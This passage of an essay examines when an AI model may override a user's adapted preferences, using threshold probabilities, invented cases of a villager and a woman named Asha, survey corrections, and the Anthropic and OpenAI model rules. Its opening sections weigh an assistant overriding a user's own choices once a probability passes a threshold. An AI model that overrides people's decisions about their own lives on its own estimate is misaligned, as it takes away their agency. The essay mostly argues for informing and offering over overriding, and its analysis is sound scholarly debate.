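Passing the threshold doesn't make an action the best one available. Suppose an offer helps one in three of the people whose adaptation is harmful, and an override helps all of them. The override beats doing nothing above a probability of 75 percent, but it beats the offer only above about 81 percent. If a gentler action would work just as well, the assistant has no reason to use force at any probability. Even if a medical examination made it nearly certain that the villager is malnourished, the assistant would have no reason to go beyond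 telling her and offering food if that would be enough.

Terlazzo would object that overriding people also wrongs those whose wants really have adapted, because it treats them as poor judges of their own good. We can subtract this wrong from B. If the insult harms Asha by 9 or more even when the suspicion is right, B falls to zero or below, and no probability justifies overriding her. The calculation makes the judgment about how bad the insult is explicit, but somebody still has to make it.

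The assistant also can't get p from Asha's behavior alone, because her choices don't change the odds the designer set between adaptation and taste. In the earlier invented example, the probability of adaptation started at 10 percent and rose to about 20 percent after three local choices. If the designer had started it at 2 percent and left taste at 40 percent, the same choices would have raised it to only about 5 percent. The learner that started at 10 percent might offer Asha a bookkeeping job, while the one that started at 2 percent wouldn't. Better figures have to come from other sources, such as Asha's own account of her past or a randomized trial with women like her.

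The word "harmful" also needs a standard. If half of the adaptations among women like Asha leave them worse off, a 20 percent chance of adaptation means a 10 percent chance of harmful adaptation, which is exactly the threshold for an offer. Measuring harm by unmet basic needs will give a different figure from measuring it by lost ambitions.

### Corrections that remove inconvenient views

Developers also collect many people's opinions to decide how a system should behave, and correcting those opinions can silence people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, discuss how to turn conflicting opinions into one decision. They point out that correcting for quirks of human psychology seems to assume that those quirks hide people's "true" values, and ask whether such values correspond to anything real. They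 also ask whether corrections might discard valuable information or let someone deliberately remove inconvenient feedback.

Suppose the owner of Asha's app wants to show employers how many jobs each user has applied for. In a survey of 100 users, 55 object and 45 agree. The owner then decides that 20 of the objectors are afraid only because employers have rejected them before, and sets their answers aside, which changes the result to 45 to 35 in favor. The owner may be sincere, because past rejection probably does explain some of the fear.

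But the 20 people know something that the others may not. If offices have ignored Asha's letters, she has good reason to think that employers will use her record against her. Her history both explains her objection and supports it, so the correction has removed some of the most useful answers in the survey.

It has also broken a standard rule of fair voting that Conitzer and colleagues call anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if two voters swap ballots. After the correction, an objection counts if it comes from a well-connected graduate but not if it comes from Asha. Conitzer and colleagues allow that AI developers may sometimes have good reasons to weight people unequally, for example when some are more experienced. But if experience is the reason, Asha arguably deserves more weight on this question.

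People are also likely to suspect adaptation selectively. A company has good reason to explain away complaints and little reason to ask whether its contented users have learned to expect too little. A developer could guard against this by publishing the rule for corrections before seeing the answers, applying it to welcome and unwelcome answers alike, and reporting both the corrected and uncorrected results. It would be safer still to use suspicion only to add options. The assistant could then show Asha a bookkeeping job because her wish may have faded, while still counting her survey answers in full.

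If a whole village has stopped expecting clean water, giving everyone's answers full weight may leave clean water off the list of things people need.

### Settling the standard in public

Sen's proposal that the public should choose and weight capabilities offers a way to avoid this difficulty, because it relies on open reasoning instead of counting people's views. Someone whose view looks adapted can hear the arguments against it and answer them, without having her view excluded. The women near Mahabubnagar changed their own minds, without any official having to discount their earlier views.

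Open discussion also makes abuse harder. The app's owner would have to tell the 20 objectors that past rejection had distorted their judgment, and they could reply that they had learned from it.

For this to work, the discussion has to include people who have lived differently. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group, as organizers do for citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives. But a representative sample of a village where everyone has adapted would share the adaptation. A discussion of norms for Asha's app should probably also include women from her district who now work in offices, and some who tried office work and came back. Sen's comparison of Indian states suggests why this helps. People in Bihar would have had trouble learning from one another how much illness they were overlooking, but people from Kerala might have told them.

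The hardest problem is that adaptation may keep people out of the discussion. Jayamma had no grievance to bring to a meeting, and a woman who lacks the courage to desire something may also lack the courage to argue for it. Li warns that asking communities to work out and communicate their own values could worsen inequality, since some have much better means of doing so than others. Nussbaum has a strong reply to Sen, because people who are hungry, frightened or unable to read can't take part as equals, so some minimum standards have to be met before the discussion that is supposed to choose them.

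Sen could accept this as a starting point, as long as people can revise the floors later. He would still rely on the value of public scrutiny, as Jansson argues, but people with very different ideas of a good life could agree on that value more easily than on a full account of what everyone needs.

Public discussion also takes time, and Asha's assistant has to choose what to show her tomorrow. In the meantime, developers have to act on a provisional standard, which the public can criticize only if the developers publish it. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company publishes its rules because people need to understand how AI is treating them, and why, so that they can question it.

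### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January, sets out the company's rules for its AI model, Claude. It says Claude should consider what users ask for, the goals behind it, and their long-term flourishing. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and not assume too much about what they "really" want. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can express its concerns but should then do it the user's way.

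Askell and colleagues judge whether a user relies on Claude too much by whether she "would endorse on reflection" her reliance. Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy never to learn to write it. For well-being more generally, they tell Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom. They note that people commonly regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of care.

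OpenAI revised its rules for the models behind ChatGPT on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a new structure built on five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

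*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. According to the passage, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these points with her. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. For instance, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can help her reconsider, but she still decides whether to send it.

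Both companies' rules describe how a good assistant behaves, so they resemble the role norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. Both also use informed preference, though OpenAI limits what a model may do with it. A prediction about what Asha would want on reflection can justify telling her something but not acting for her. In terms of the threshold rule, both companies set a fairly low threshold for informing, offering and asking, and a very high one for overriding someone's decisions about her own life.

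This might work well for the villager. If she asked how to make a sack of grain last longer, an assistant that cared about her flourishing could mention the signs of malnutrition and where to find a clinic. The rules give less guidance about Asha. On reflection, she would endorse her present work, so the reflection test gives an assistant no reason to mention bookkeeping. Anthropic's concern for long-term flourishing and OpenAI's for human agency might provide a reason, but neither specifies how much weight to give a wish that faded twenty years ago. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of OpenAI's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

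The rules also describe what the companies are aiming for, which may differ from what their models do. Askell and colleagues say Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

Neither set of rules came from the kind of negotiation Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, developers direct their applications within its limits, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. Anthropic has a similar arrangement and lets businesses restrict what Claude does in their products if they plausibly have a legitimate reason. If Asha's app ran on Claude, its owner could probably tell Claude to discuss only the jobs already on her screen, and Asha would have a say over the standard only after Anthropic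 and the owner.

Critics have asked whose values the companies chose. An article in Lawfare describes Claude's constitution as strongly Western and individualist, with personal autonomy at its center. An assistant guided by it might think something was wrong when the woman who returned to a traditional home wanted to put her family first. But the assistant need not think so, because respecting her autonomy also means accepting her decision.

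In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic base the undefined ethical terms in its constitution on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would bring the constitution closer to a capability floor, one that governments, rather than a company, had publicly agreed on. The Declaration covers food, medical care, education and fair pay. An assistant could use it to justify concern about the villager's diet or Asha's wages, but not to decide whether Asha would be better off keeping accounts than serving in a shop.
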